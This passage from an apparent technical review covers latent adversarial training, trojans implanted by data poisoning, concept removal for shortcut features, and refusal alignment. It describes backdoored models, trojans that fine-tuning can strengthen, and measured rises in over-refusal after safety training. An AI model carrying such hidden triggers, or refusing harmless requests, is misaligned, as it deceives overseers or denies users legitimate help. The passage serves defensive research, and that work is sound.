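Commenting on Jermyn's proposal, Zeyu Qin objected that selectively changing a model's internal state is no easier than searching for bad inputs. Finding some internal change that raises the loss is easy, and in language models it is much easier than searching over text, because activations, unlike words, vary continuously. Being selective is harder, because a change that raises the loss need not correspond to a fault that any real input could trigger. In the bird classifier, the search might change the model's representation of the bird into that of another kind of bird instead of exposing the shortcut.

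Another commenter, Jozdien, asked whether the training would push even an honest model towards internals that are harder to manipulate. Casper replied that a model could do this deliberately only if it knew its own activations and could control them, which he considered a significant challenge. But ordinary gradient descent can have a similar effect without deliberate effort, as in the early networks whose activations grew until a fixed perturbation hardly mattered.

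Singh, Sinha and colleagues (2019) found in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models* that image networks trained on perturbed inputs still contained sub-networks that were easy to disrupt. Training against perturbations of the hidden layers improved robustness and test accuracy on several datasets, but these don't measure which features the networks relied on.

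### Trojans as a stand-in for shortcuts

To test whether latent training removes faults that developers don't know about, an experimenter needs a fault whose details are known. Casper and colleagues used trojans, which they implanted by training on poisoned data. A trojan is a hidden, fixed wrong response to a trigger, such as a patch in the corner of an image. The experimenter can withhold the trigger during later training and then measure how much of the response remains.

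Unlike a trojan, which is inactive on clean data and so isn't preserved by clean training, a natural shortcut helps the model fit its training data. In Waterbirds, the background helps the classifier on 95% of the training images, and each of those images reinforces the shortcut.

The earlier regression example, in which shape and background have a correlation of 0.8 and only shape determines the output, shows how much this matters. We add a third coordinate for a trigger, which is zero on all clean data, and give it an initial weight of 2. The table shows the best weights for clean data, with the strength of the perturbation penalty fixed at $\lambda = 0.5$.

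| | Shape | Background | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean fine-tuning without perturbation | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Clean fine-tuning with perturbation | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0 |

Without perturbation, the trigger's weight receives no gradient and does not change. Perturbation penalizes every weight, and the trigger's weight shrinks to zero because it does not help the model fit the training data. The background's weight does help, and it grows. In this model, the same training removes a trojan and creates a reliance on the background, so success against trojans would be poor evidence about natural shortcuts.

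### How the experiments worked

Casper and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on poisoned data to implant eight trojans, then fine-tuned it on clean data with either latent, input-level or random perturbations. For text, the input-level perturbations changed the vectors that represent words. The random perturbations served as a control and changed the hidden layer within the same size limit as the latent perturbations, which were found by search.

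A random perturbation is a weaker control than its matching size suggests, because little of it lies along any particular concept direction. In a space of $d$ dimensions, the typical component along such a direction is only $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the perturbation's length. Llama-2-7B represents each word or fragment with 4,096 numbers, so that component is one sixty-fourth of the length. If latent training beats the control, the choice of direction matters, but this doesn't show which concepts the search moved.

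They chose the layer by trying several and comparing performance on clean and attacked data. Neurons in a hidden layer can have very different ranges, so they also tried a size limit that allowed larger changes to neurons that vary more, although this made no clear difference. They ran each method with several limits, but acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret and that there is no principled way to choose it.

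| | Images | Text classification | Text generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | ResNet-50 | DeBERTa-v3-large | Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Task | Label ImageNet photographs | Detect descriptions of injuries | Continue text without harmful content |
| Layer perturbed | Output of the last residual block | 3 of 24 | 4 of 32 |
| Trojans | Four patches and four natural features, each leading to a wrong label | Eight mislabelled sentences, each repeated 250 times | Eight keywords, each followed by a nonsensical sentence |

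In the image network, only an averaging step and one linear layer come after the perturbed layer. This is exactly where Jermyn did not want the Surgeon to operate. There is no further computation in which a flipped switch could take effect, so the perturbation acts almost directly on the class scores. The averaging covers 49 positions, which means that a perturbation of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ can move the averaged representation by at most $\epsilon/7$. It can therefore change the difference between the scores of classes $j$ and $y$ by at most

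$$\frac{\epsilon}{7}\,\lVert w_j - w_y\rVert_2$$

where $w_j$ and $w_y$ are the weights of the two classes. This is close to the linear readout that the theory describes, except that the earlier layers can also change during training. The language models, which the search perturbed near the input, are a better test of Jermyn's argument.

### Results by task

For each method, Casper and colleagues compared many saved models by their changes in clean performance and robustness. The Pareto curve joins the models that no other model beats on both. The researchers compared how much latent and input-level training increased the area under this curve. In the results below, a figure of 68% means that latent training increased the area by 68% more than input-level training did, not that accuracy rose by 68 points.

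| Test | Advantage of latent over input-level training |
|---|---|
| Images: 18 kinds of attack not used in training | 68% |
| Images: trojans triggered by a patch | 68% |
| Images: trojans triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% |
| Text classification: attacks written by people | 1.1% |
| Text classification: trojans | 1.0% |
| Text generation: trojans, Anthropic-HH data | Latent training better |
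| Text generation: trojans, BeaverTails data | Input-level training better |

The advantage almost vanished when the trigger was a natural feature that already occurs in photographs, which is the trigger most like a lake behind a bird. Some clean ImageNet photographs presumably contain these features and have the correct label. If so, the model can unlearn the trojan from these counterexamples under any of the methods. A patch never appears in clean photographs, so whether that trojan survives depends more on the kind of perturbation. The natural-feature result may therefore be too optimistic about all the methods when a shortcut has few or no counterexamples, as in Waterbirds.

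The small differences in text classification are less surprising given that input-level training perturbed the vectors that enter the network and latent training perturbed a layer only three steps later. Latent training did best where a model balanced clean and robust performance evenly, but not in every case. In a separate comparison of layers, averaged over three training runs, most early layers worked fairly well and layer 3 worked best.

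The text-generation experiments used the same eight trojans with two datasets. Anthropic-HH contains pairs of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, and BeaverTails contains answers labelled harmless or harmful. In each case the model first trained on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, with the trojans among the desirable ones, and then on 10,000 desirable examples alone. Latent training removed the trojans better than input-level training with Anthropic-HH but worse with BeaverTails, where it was still better at making the model forget harmful text. A method that is better at suppressing unwanted behaviour in general can therefore be worse at removing a particular hidden response, and which method works better can depend on the choice of clean data.

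### Runs that strengthened a trojan

In some text-generation runs, fine-tuning made a trojan stronger, even though the fine-tuning data contained no trojans. The model gave the nonsensical sentence a higher probability after its keyword than it had before fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues observed this with random, input-level and latent perturbation, for certain settings and stopping times. They also cite *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues found another case of adversarial training entrenching a trojan in a language model.

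These runs contradict the simple regression model, which predicts that perturbation shrinks any weight that is idle on clean data. They also don't fit the usual explanation of entrenchment, because an idle trojan produces no labels for training to reward on clean data.

Random perturbation, the control, also entrenched a trojan, so the effect doesn't require a search for the worst direction. It may not require perturbation at all. Casper and colleagues compared three methods that all perturb the model, and without a run of plain fine-tuning we can't separate the effect of perturbation from that of further training. One possible explanation is that further training on desirable examples alone moved the model back towards the kind of text in which it learned the trojans, which were originally among the desirable examples.

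Whatever the cause, this is a practical problem for anyone who uses these methods against unknown faults, because a trojan can be stronger at one stopping point than at another. Casper and colleagues had the keywords, so they could measure the difference. A developer without the keywords would see only the performance on clean data and on known attacks, and might stop at the wrong time. The experiments did not test whether a strengthened trojan also took more training to remove.

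Input-level training had an unintended effect on images as well, making most of the saved models from most runs more vulnerable to the 18 held-out attacks.

### Telling the search what to look for

The search becomes more selective if the developer knows roughly what the bad behaviour looks like. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, tested this on five language models with trojans that another group had implanted. They used a separate collection of harmful text, without the triggers or the models' responses to them. They perturbed layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 and trained the models to prefer harmless answers despite the perturbation.

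Aiming the search at harmful text in this way made the training much more effective at removing the trojans in all five models, with no substantial evidence that it harmed their ordinary performance. This supports Jermyn's argument that a search inside the model can find a fault without its trigger. It also partly answers Qin's objection, because knowing the bad output made the search selective.

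The same help isn't available for a typical shortcut, because an output like "landbird" is wrong only for some images, whereas harmful text is recognizable as bad wherever it appears. A search for changes that make the model output "landbird" on every image of a waterbird could alter either the background or the bird.

### A more concentrated representation of refusal

Latent training can also change how a model encodes a concept. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of Llama-2-7b-chat: the original with standard safety training, one with additional input-level adversarial training, and one with latent adversarial training at layer 4. The experiments used the code and settings of Casper and colleagues.

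For 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, they subtracted one instruction's representation from the other's and looked for the directions along which these differences varied most. The table shows how much of the variance the two leading directions explain.

| Version | First direction | Second direction | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safety training | 49.4% | 4.8% | 54.2% |
| Input-level adversarial training | 43.8% | 4.8% | 48.6% |
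| Latent adversarial training | 54% | 20% | 74% |

Abbas and colleagues found that latent perturbations concentrated refusal in two directions, which held about three quarters of the variance. Most of the change came from the second direction, whose share of the variance was four times as large as in the other versions. They had expected the perturbations to spread refusal over more directions.

The finding concerns what the model encodes, but it does not establish what the two directions mean, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. The harmful instructions came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so the pairs may differ in topic, wording and style as well as in harmfulness. A direction that separates them might represent the harm in a request, which is the core feature for deciding whether to refuse, or vocabulary that usually accompanies harm. Latent training could concentrate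 either. Testing pairs that share their vocabulary and differ only in harmfulness would help distinguish these possibilities, as would testing more than one model.

### What the 2026 variants change

Most later work on language models uses latent training to make them refuse harmful requests more reliably, including disguised ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that earlier versions train models against too narrow a range of failures, because each step pushes the model in a single direction or towards one fixed harmful answer. Their method learns up to 512 directions at once without specifying a harmful answer.

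It adds each direction $v_k$ to an early layer and records the average shift $c_k$ that this causes in a deeper layer over a batch of harmful requests. The search then chooses the directions to maximize the nuclear norm of the matrix of shifts, which is the sum of its singular values:

$$\max_{v_1,\dots,v_K} \big\lVert [c_1,\dots,c_K] \big\rVert_*$$

The nuclear norm rewards shifts that are large and different from one another. Two identical shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of 1.41, while two perpendicular shifts of the same length have a nuclear norm of 2. The model then trains to refuse harmful requests under every direction, and to answer harmless requests as the original model did.

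On Qwen2.5-7B, the average harmfulness score over seven kinds of attack fell from 29.4 to 4.1, compared with 10.2 for latent training with a fixed target. Using 64 especially dissimilar directions worked as well as using all 512. Chen and colleagues conclude that the variety of the directions matters more than their number. The comparison with the fixed target can't isolate the effect of variety, because that version has both a single direction and a target. Using 64 similar directions would have been a better control.

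*Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the training data, which contains no harmful requests, only 66 statements from personality questionnaires that express undesirable traits, such as "I insult people". The search perturbs the input vectors and four hidden layers to make the model agree with these statements, and the model trains to answer that it does not agree. On Qwen3-8B, 30 training steps brought the success rate of attacks close to zero, while scores on standard knowledge and reasoning tests stayed about the same.

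Merzouk and colleagues hypothesize that desirable personality traits and harm avoidance share structure inside the model. But in their controls, attack success could also fall to a low level when they reversed the answers, shuffled them or used traits unrelated to safety. These versions lost much more of their general ability, so the content of the statements matters for keeping the model useful. Resistance to attacks, however, doesn't seem to depend on the model learning the right traits.

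The main training set also allows a simple shortcut. Every statement has the same correct answer, so a model can succeed by disagreeing regardless of the statement. This would not necessarily make it refuse everything else, and the preserved test scores suggest that it didn't. Merzouk and colleagues say that their explanation would need evidence from the model's representations, such as a comparison of the directions for disagreement and refusal.

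*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) combines the latent method with updates restricted to a few directions to make adversarial training more efficient.

None of these studies measured reliance on spurious features. Their closest measure is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because they resemble harmful ones. Such requests play a similar role to waterbirds on land, since the superficial cue suggests one answer and the content requires another. Chen and colleagues report these rates:

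| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 5.6% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Latent training with a fixed target | 21.5% | 38.4% | 4.7% |
| Latent training without a target | 12.5% | 19.5% | 4.2% |

Every form of latent training in the table increased over-refusal. On a harder set of harmless requests, Merzouk and colleagues found an over-refusal rate of 53% for the original Qwen3-8B, 66% after training on personality statements and 99% after latent training on harmful requests. These increases could mean that the models came to rely more on suspicious wording, or that they became more cautious in general while using the same features as before. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by varying the suspicious wording while keeping the request harmless, and checking whether the wording influences refusal more after training than before.

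### Aiming noise at the likely shortcut

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, do measure what latent perturbation does to a shortcut, though with random noise instead of a worst-case search. Their network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and trains to reconstruct the image from it, under a penalty that encourages each number to represent a separate property. They then add noise to the list $z$ while a classifier learns from it:

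$$\bar z = z + \alpha\,(v \odot e), \qquad v_j = \big|\mathrm{corr}(z_j, y)\big|$$

Here $e$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets its overall strength, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The numbers that correlate most with the label get the most noise, on the assumption that they represent the shortcut. For small $\alpha$, the noise penalizes the classifier's squared sensitivity to each number in proportion to $\alpha^2 v_j^2$, and adds a term for the curvature of the classifier's response. Colour in coloured digits had a measured correlation of 0.72, and a number with that correlation gets about 50 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.1.

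On the coloured digits, the targeted noise improved accuracy when the colours were reversed, but equal noise on every number in the hidden layer did not. Targeting also depended on the network separating colour from shape, and when it mixed them, accuracy fell to about 10%, the same as with ordinary training. The table gives results for several datasets. The training sets for the first three rows contained no counterexamples.

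| Test | Ordinary training | Targeted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, accuracy when colours reverse | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| CelebA hair colour, worst group | 27.5% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 23.9% | 31.0% |
| Waterbirds with counterexamples and a pretrained network, worst group | 72.6% | 87.3% |

The method needs no annotations of the shortcut, but it assumes that the shortcut correlates with the label more strongly than the core feature does. The coloured digits suit this assumption because a quarter of their labels are deliberately wrong, which limits the digit's correlation with the label to 0.5. In Waterbirds, the bird always determines the label, so a single number that captured the kind of bird perfectly would have a correlation of 1 and receive more noise than numbers that captured the background. The method can work there only if the network captures the bird poorly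 or spreads information about it over several numbers that each correlate weakly with the label.

Pal and colleagues attribute the small gain on Waterbirds without counterexamples to the complex background, which is hard to separate from the bird when the network starts from pixels. Starting from a pretrained network gave much better results, but that experiment also restored the counterexamples, so we can't attribute the improvement to better separation alone.

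## Experiments that remove a named shortcut concept

Developers sometimes know which shortcut a model is likely to use and can label it. When training a bird classifier on Waterbirds, they can mark each background as land or water, and a hospital can list the scans that carry a particular clinic's stamp. The linear theory favours targeting one concept over targeting every direction at once, and these labels make that possible. But the labels describe images, so the developer still has to find the concept inside the representation, where it may be hard to separate from the core feature.

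### Three ways to use the labels

*Null-space projection* starts with a linear probe that predicts the concept from the representation $h$. The developer removes the probe's direction from $h$, as in concept ablation, then trains a new probe on what is left and removes its direction too. This continues until the probes do no better than chance. The classifier that uses $h$ can stay unchanged.

*Adversarial removal* trains the network and a concept classifier $a$ against each other. If $c_i$ is the concept label of image $x_i$, training alternates between

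$$\min_a \sum_i L\big(a(f(x_i)), c_i\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \min_{f,\,g} \sum_i \Big[L\big(g(f(x_i)), y_i\big) - L\big(a(f(x_i)), c_i\big)\Big]$$

The left-hand step makes $a$ better at reading the concept. The right-hand step changes the representation to make the main task easier and the concept harder to read. Despite the similar name, this differs from adversarial training because it doesn't perturb the image or the representation.

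*Gradient penalization* leaves the concept in the representation and discourages the model from responding to it. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, fine-tune a trained network with an extra loss term:

$$\big(\nabla_h\, g(h)^\top s\big)^2$$

Here $s$ is the concept direction, and the expression in brackets is the rate at which the output changes as $h$ moves along it. The method freezes every layer up to $h$ during fine-tuning, because $s$ might otherwise come to represent something else. Of the three methods, this one comes closest to training for robustness in concept space, but only along one direction and for very small movements.

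### Why a gender probe learns about professions

Projection and adversarial removal both rely on a classifier to locate the concept. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue that such a classifier also tends to use core features, even under favourable conditions in which the representation is frozen, the concept and the main task occupy separate coordinates, and the concept coordinates alone predict the concept perfectly. They also assume that the task coordinates predict the concept for the examples closest to the ideal classifier's boundary.

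The probe in their proof has the maximum margin, so its boundary is as far as possible from the nearest example. Under mild conditions, a linear classifier trained long enough with the usual logistic loss approaches the same boundary.

In their example, a developer wants to remove gender from a classifier that predicts people's profession. The first four people in the table below form a small training set for the gender probe, with numbers chosen to make the effect easy to see.

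| Profession | Gender | Distance to boundary, gender-only probe | Distance to boundary, probe on the sum | Profession after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| −1 | +3 | 3 | 1.41 | −2 |
| +1 | −3 | 3 | 1.41 | +2 |
| +1 (new person) | +3 | 3 | 2.83 | −1 |

Both probes classify everyone's gender correctly. The probe on the sum of gender and profession keeps the nearest person further from the boundary, so the maximum-margin probe uses profession as much as gender. Profession agrees with gender only for the two people near the boundary, so it predicts gender no better than chance across the four training examples. The maximum-margin probe still uses profession because of those two people.

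Projection replaces the profession coordinate $p$ with $(p-q)/2$, where $q$ is the gender coordinate. A classifier that used only profession now gives gender equal weight and gets the new person's profession wrong. A second projection would remove everything that remains, because the representation started with only two dimensions. Kumar and colleagues prove that enough projections can also destroy all the information in larger representations.

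Adversarial removal has a related weakness, in that it can leave the network using the concept it was meant to remove. Suppose four people have profession and gender coordinates (+1, +1), (−1, −1), (+3, −1) and (−3, +1), and the network must compress each pair into one number. If it keeps only the profession coordinate, the sign of that number gives everyone's profession correctly and gender correctly for half of them. The sign of the two coordinates' sum is equally accurate for both. But when the sum is divided by √2 to put it on the same scale, everyone is at least 1.41 from the profession boundary, compared with 1 for profession alone. The gender classifier's accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two solutions, and training on profession favours the sum, which includes gender, because its margin is larger.

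### Clean classifiers that began to use the concept

To test these predictions without the assumptions, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers only on examples with the same concept value, so the concept could not help predict the label during training. A removal method should leave such a classifier unchanged.

| Dataset | Main task | Concept to remove |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence contradict another? | Negation words |
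| Twitter-PAN16 | Does a tweet mention another user? | Author's gender |
| Twitter-AAE | Is a tweet positive or negative? | Author's race |
| Synthetic-Text | Does a sentence contain a number word? | Sentence length |

The experiments varied how often the concept agreed with the task label in the data used for removal, starting at 50%, which means no correlation. On MultiNLI, repeated projection reduced the clean classifier to random guessing at every level above 50%. On the two Twitter datasets, accuracy fell below 60% when concept and label were correlated. On the synthetic text, accuracy eventually fell to chance at every level, and it fell faster when the correlation was stronger.

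Stopping the projections early can leave the classifier more sensitive to the concept than it was at the start. With 80% agreement on the synthetic text, accuracy first dropped at about the seventh projection. By then, changing the concept in a sentence moved the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than it had before any projection. Accuracy dropped even though these models had not used the removed concept, which is a problem for *Amnesic Probing* because it treats such a drop as evidence that a model used the concept.

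For adversarial removal, Kumar and colleagues measured reliance on the concept with a spuriousness score:

$$\psi = \left|\,1 - \frac{A}{A^*}\right|$$

$A$ is the classifier's accuracy on the groups where concept and label disagree, and $A^*$ is a clean classifier's accuracy on the same groups. On MultiNLI, adversarial removal lowered the score compared with ordinary training but left it well above zero. It did not significantly reduce the score on the other three datasets. A clean MultiNLI classifier began to rely on negation words after adversarial removal.

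The concept classifier's accuracy did not clearly reveal this problem. On MultiNLI, it fell only to about the level of the correlation between concept and label, as it would have if removal had succeeded. For example, if negation accompanies contradiction in 80% of cases, a representation of contradiction alone predicts negation 80% of the time.

### Concept examples from outside the training set

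In *Deep Concept Removal*, Klochkov, Ton and colleagues (2023) train the concept classifier on a separate set of images in which the concept is not correlated with the label. For classifying coloured digits, they use letters in random colours. For classifying blond hair in CelebA, where gender is the shortcut, they use only people with brown hair, so that the gender classifier cannot learn to use blondness to predict gender.

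Their method also changes the adversarial objective. It penalizes the squared length of the concept classifier's weights instead of maximizing the classifier's error. They reason that small weights mean the representation holds little information about the concept. A network could also shrink those weights by enlarging its whole representation, so they normalize the layers. They apply the penalty at several layers because penalizing only the last hidden layer worked less well in one test on striped digits. That network reached 84% accuracy on digits without stripes, and also penalizing a wide middle layer raised this to about 98%.

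The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of ordinary training and Group DRO, which uses group labels for the training images.

| Dataset | Concept examples | Ordinary training | Concept removal | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | People with brown hair | 79.7% | 83.9% | 86.9% |
| Coloured digits | Letters in random colours | 0.2% | 57.4% | 72.7% |
| Striped digits | Letters with and without stripes | 93.0% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
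| Waterbirds | Validation images | 85.5% | 68.2% | 87.1% |

The result for coloured digits is uncertain because its standard deviation over five runs was 16.8 points. On Waterbirds, concept removal did 17 points worse than ordinary training. Klochkov and colleagues suggest that low-level features such as backgrounds are more deeply embedded in a network than high-level ones and are harder to remove. Alternatively, the penalty may have removed features of the bird along with the background. Retraining the last layer on balanced data could show whether this happened.

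In another test, Klochkov and colleagues removed every blond man from the CelebA training set. Their method classified 81.1% of blond men correctly with a ResNet-18 and 80.3% with a ResNet-50, compared with 73.3% and 76.8% after ordinary training. The results varied by several points between runs, and the validation images used to choose the settings still included blond men. With the ResNet-50, the worst accuracy among the remaining groups fell from 80.8% to 77.9%.

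### Changing the response instead of the representation

Dreyer and colleagues tested gradient penalization on four shortcuts. They brightened hand X-rays from one age group, hid a message in the pixel values of images of one class of skin lesion, and stamped the time on half the ImageNet photographs of tench, a fish. The fourth shortcut occurs naturally in CelebA, where people with visible collars are rarely blond. The table gives accuracy for a VGG-16 network on images that contain the artifact. "Adding" is the method from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, which adds the artifact's direction to every representation during fine-tuning. "Projection" suppresses the direction at test time without retraining the model.

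| Shortcut | No correction | Projection | Adding | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 49.8% | 77.4% | 69.0% | 77.7% |
| Hidden message | 34.9% | 49.0% | 49.5% | 57.0% |
| Timestamp | 43.5% | 62.6% | 60.9% | 62.6% |
| Collar | 82.8% | 60.8% | 90.4% | 92.6% |

The gradient penalty also did best on all four shortcuts in the other two networks tested. It usually lowered accuracy only slightly on images without the artifact, although on skin lesions it lowered an EfficientNet-B0's accuracy from 84.2% to 78.7%. Projection lowered the same network's accuracy to 19.7%.

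A low penalty doesn't show that the shortcut is gone, because it measures only the slope at the training images. A nonlinear classifier could respond weakly to small changes to a lake or a forest and still give different answers for the two. For three of the shortcuts, Dreyer and colleagues ran a stronger check by inserting the whole artifact into the test images.

Their results also depended on how they found the concept direction. Because they had inserted three of the artifacts themselves, they could measure how each one moved the representation. In VGG-16, the difference between the average representations of images with and without the artifact had a cosine similarity of more than 0.9 with the average movement. Directions from support vector machines and other regression methods stayed below 0.6. The direction that best separates two groups need not point from one to the other, as with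 the gender probe that learned about professions. Penalties based on the better-aligned directions also gave higher accuracy on images with the artifact.

The penalty can apply to a single class, which helps when the same concept is spurious for one class and useful for another. A timestamp shouldn't count as evidence of a tench, but the features that represent it help a network recognise a digital clock. Projection and adding lowered accuracy on clocks and related classes, while a penalty on the tench output alone did not.

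### Protecting the core feature

A developer can also name the features that the model should use. Corbetta, Six Dijkstra and colleagues (2025), in *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging*, did this for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease whose early signs include tiny swellings in blood vessels. They made pairs of artificial images from the same healthy retina, pasting patches with these swellings onto one copy and patches of healthy tissue from a different retina onto the other. Both images in a pair contain pasted patches, so the main difference between them is the swelling. One version of their training loss then pulls each representation towards the core concept directions:

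$$1 - \cos\big(h,\, \Pi h\big)$$

where $\Pi$ projects $h$ onto the space that those directions span.

The researchers created a shortcut by adding visual markers that matched the diagnosis in training and reversing them in the test. The method helped very little when they tuned it on validation images with the original markers, because tuning favoured models that used the markers. Settings taken from experiments with simple coloured shapes worked much better. On five retina datasets from other sources, without added markers, average balanced accuracy rose only from 57.2% to 58.3% (guessing would give 50%). Accuracy on the original source fell from 96.8% to 94.7%.

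Pulling representations towards a core direction doesn't rule out the shortcut, because the network could satisfy the loss by moving the representation of every image with a certain marker along the direction for swellings. Corbetta and colleagues got their best results by computing the directions once, at the start, while the network kept changing, so those directions may have stopped representing swellings. Dreyer and colleagues avoid this risk by freezing the earlier layers.

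Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use regions of the image instead of concept directions. A language model lists visible features for each class, such as a long beak for a bird, and a segmentation model marks where these appear in each training image. Fine-tuning then adjusts the relevance map, which estimates how much each patch contributed to the model's answer. If $S$ is the set of marked patches, $\bar S$ the rest, and $\Phi_p$ the relevance of patch $p$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss includes

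$$-\frac{\lambda_1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} \log \Phi_p \;-\; \frac{\lambda_2}{|\bar S|}\sum_{p \in \bar S} \log(1-\Phi_p)$$

The left-hand term rewards relevance on the named features, and the right-hand term penalizes it everywhere else. Another term encourages the model to stay confident in the class it already predicts. The procedure uses 1,500 images, three from each of 500 ImageNet classes.

The table shows how ViT-B, a vision transformer, performed when Elisha and colleagues removed each term. ImageNet-A consists of natural photographs that standard ImageNet models fail on.

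| Training | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | Ordinary ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.1% | 35.1% | 81.5% |
| Full method | 24.1% | 42.3% | 82.6% |
| Without the penalty outside the named features | 19.1% | 41.7% | 82.5% |
| Without the reward on the named features | 24.1% | 42.1% | 81.3% |
| Without the term for the predicted class | 18.0% | 39.7% | 79.8% |

The reward on the named features had little effect on results for the two harder datasets. Naming those features may matter mostly because it determines which parts of the image are exempt from the penalty. The term for the predicted class mattered more, probably because without it the model can improve its relevance map while its predictions get worse.

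Across four networks, accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by an average of 7.3 points for the classes used in fine-tuning and 8.0 points for the others, so the models didn't just learn which patches to use for particular classes. Elisha and colleagues also conclude that marking individual concepts works better than marking the whole object. Marking concepts scored 26.1% on ImageNet-A and marking the whole object scored 24.1%, but the full method also scored 24.1% in the table above, so the two-point difference is weak evidence.

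Neither ImageNet-A nor ObjectNet isolates the effect of the background, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing shortcuts. Region masks also can't isolate a shortcut that covers the whole image. When Dreyer and colleagues tried an older mask-based method on the brightened X-rays, accuracy stayed at 49.8%.

### When a concept has no single direction

Linear erasure has an exact condition. An affine map $r(h) = Ph + b$ prevents every linear classifier from predicting the concept better than a constant guess if

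$$P\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, c) = 0$$

Linear erasure does not guarantee that a nonlinear classifier can't recover the concept. Suppose a representation contains a bird's shape and size, each coded as +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The background is water exactly when the two values agree. The average representation is then (0, 0) for both backgrounds, so the representation already has zero covariance with the background. The least disruptive linear eraser therefore changes nothing, yet a small nonlinear network can read the background perfectly. No method can erase the background and keep both shape and size, because together they determine it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) similarly notes that projection may have to remove dimensions that carry other information when a representation encodes a concept nonlinearly.

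Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, which appeared at ICML 2026 as *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention*. They measure the damage from an edit $r$ by the average squared distance between the edited and original representations, $\mathbb{E}\lVert r(h) - h\rVert^2$. According to their theorem, any edit that makes the representation independent of the concept without turning every representation into the same vector does more damage than replacing each one with the overall average.

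The theorem is too strong as worded. If shape and background are each +1 or −1 and vary independently, setting the background coordinate to zero erases the background and changes the representation by 1, while replacing both coordinates with their averages changes it by 2. The proof treats the edited and original representations as uncorrelated once the concept is known, which is false whenever the edit preserves something useful, such as shape. The example with shape and size supports the weaker conclusion that clean erasure is possible for some encodings and impossible for others.

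Yang, Chen and colleagues trained language models to list the unsafe concepts in a request before refusing or answering it, so that harmful concepts would be easier to erase. They combined this with fine-tuning that adds small learned vectors to a model's activations. The average success rate of disguised harmful requests against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 44.9% to 10.4%, and scores on mathematics tests rose slightly. With an affine edit that involved no training, the success rate was similar, at 9.3%, but the model solved only 7.3% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with about 55% for the other versions.

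Plots of the hidden layers show harmful and harmless requests further apart after the new training. However, the model also writes out its assessment before it answers, and this alone could make it refuse more reliably. The attack results therefore can't show how much the change in the representation contributed.

### Why removal fails in some experiments and works in others

The strength of the correlation in the training data does not explain the difference. Kumar and colleagues found that projection made a classifier use the concept when concept and label agreed 80% of the time. Klochkov and colleagues improved on ordinary training even though the correlations were stronger, with colour matching the label 90% of the time and stripes 95%.

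The correlation in the concept examples seems to matter more. Kumar and colleagues trained their concept classifiers on data in which the concept was correlated with the task label, whereas letters in random colours have no such correlation. With correlated data, full independence from the concept is the wrong goal. On the Waterbirds training set, a classifier whose answers were statistically independent of the background could get at most 78% of the images right, less than two percentage points better than always answering "landbird". A classifier that used only the bird would get them all right, but its answers would still correlate with the background.

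How a method protects the core feature also matters. Projection has no term for the main task, so it can delete useful directions. Adversarial removal has one, but when the shortcut correlates with the label, that term also rewards using the shortcut. Gradient penalization keeps the representation fixed and changes only how later layers respond to it, so any core features already encoded there remain available.

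These explanations are tentative because the studies used different datasets, networks and removal methods. But Klochkov and colleagues varied the source of the concept examples while keeping the method and task fixed. On striped digits, using letters instead of digits as concept examples lowered accuracy by only about 3%, so the examples need not closely resemble the training images. Deep concept removal failed on Waterbirds even with separate concept examples and a term for the main task, so these do not guarantee success. A harder test for gradient penalization would be to apply it to a classifier that never used the concept, as Kumar and colleagues did with projection and adversarial removal, and measure whether the classifier starts using it.

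## Whether concept detectors contain shortcuts of their own

A direction that a developer labels "wing shape" may partly represent water, because probes pick up whatever correlates with their concept. *Concept bottleneck models* are a good place to study this problem, since everything they use to reach an answer passes through a layer of named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train one part of the network to predict the concepts and another to predict the answer from them:

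$$\hat c = f(x), \qquad \hat y = g(\hat c)$$

For bird photographs, $\hat c$ holds 112 values for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, and $\hat y$ is one of 200 species. *Independent* training fits $g$ to the true concept values. *Sequential* training fits $f$ first and then fits $g$ to $f$'s predictions, and *joint* training fits $f$ and $g$ together. A person can correct a wrong concept value and see how the answer changes, but this fixes only that answer, not the detector.

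### Shortcuts above and below the concept layer

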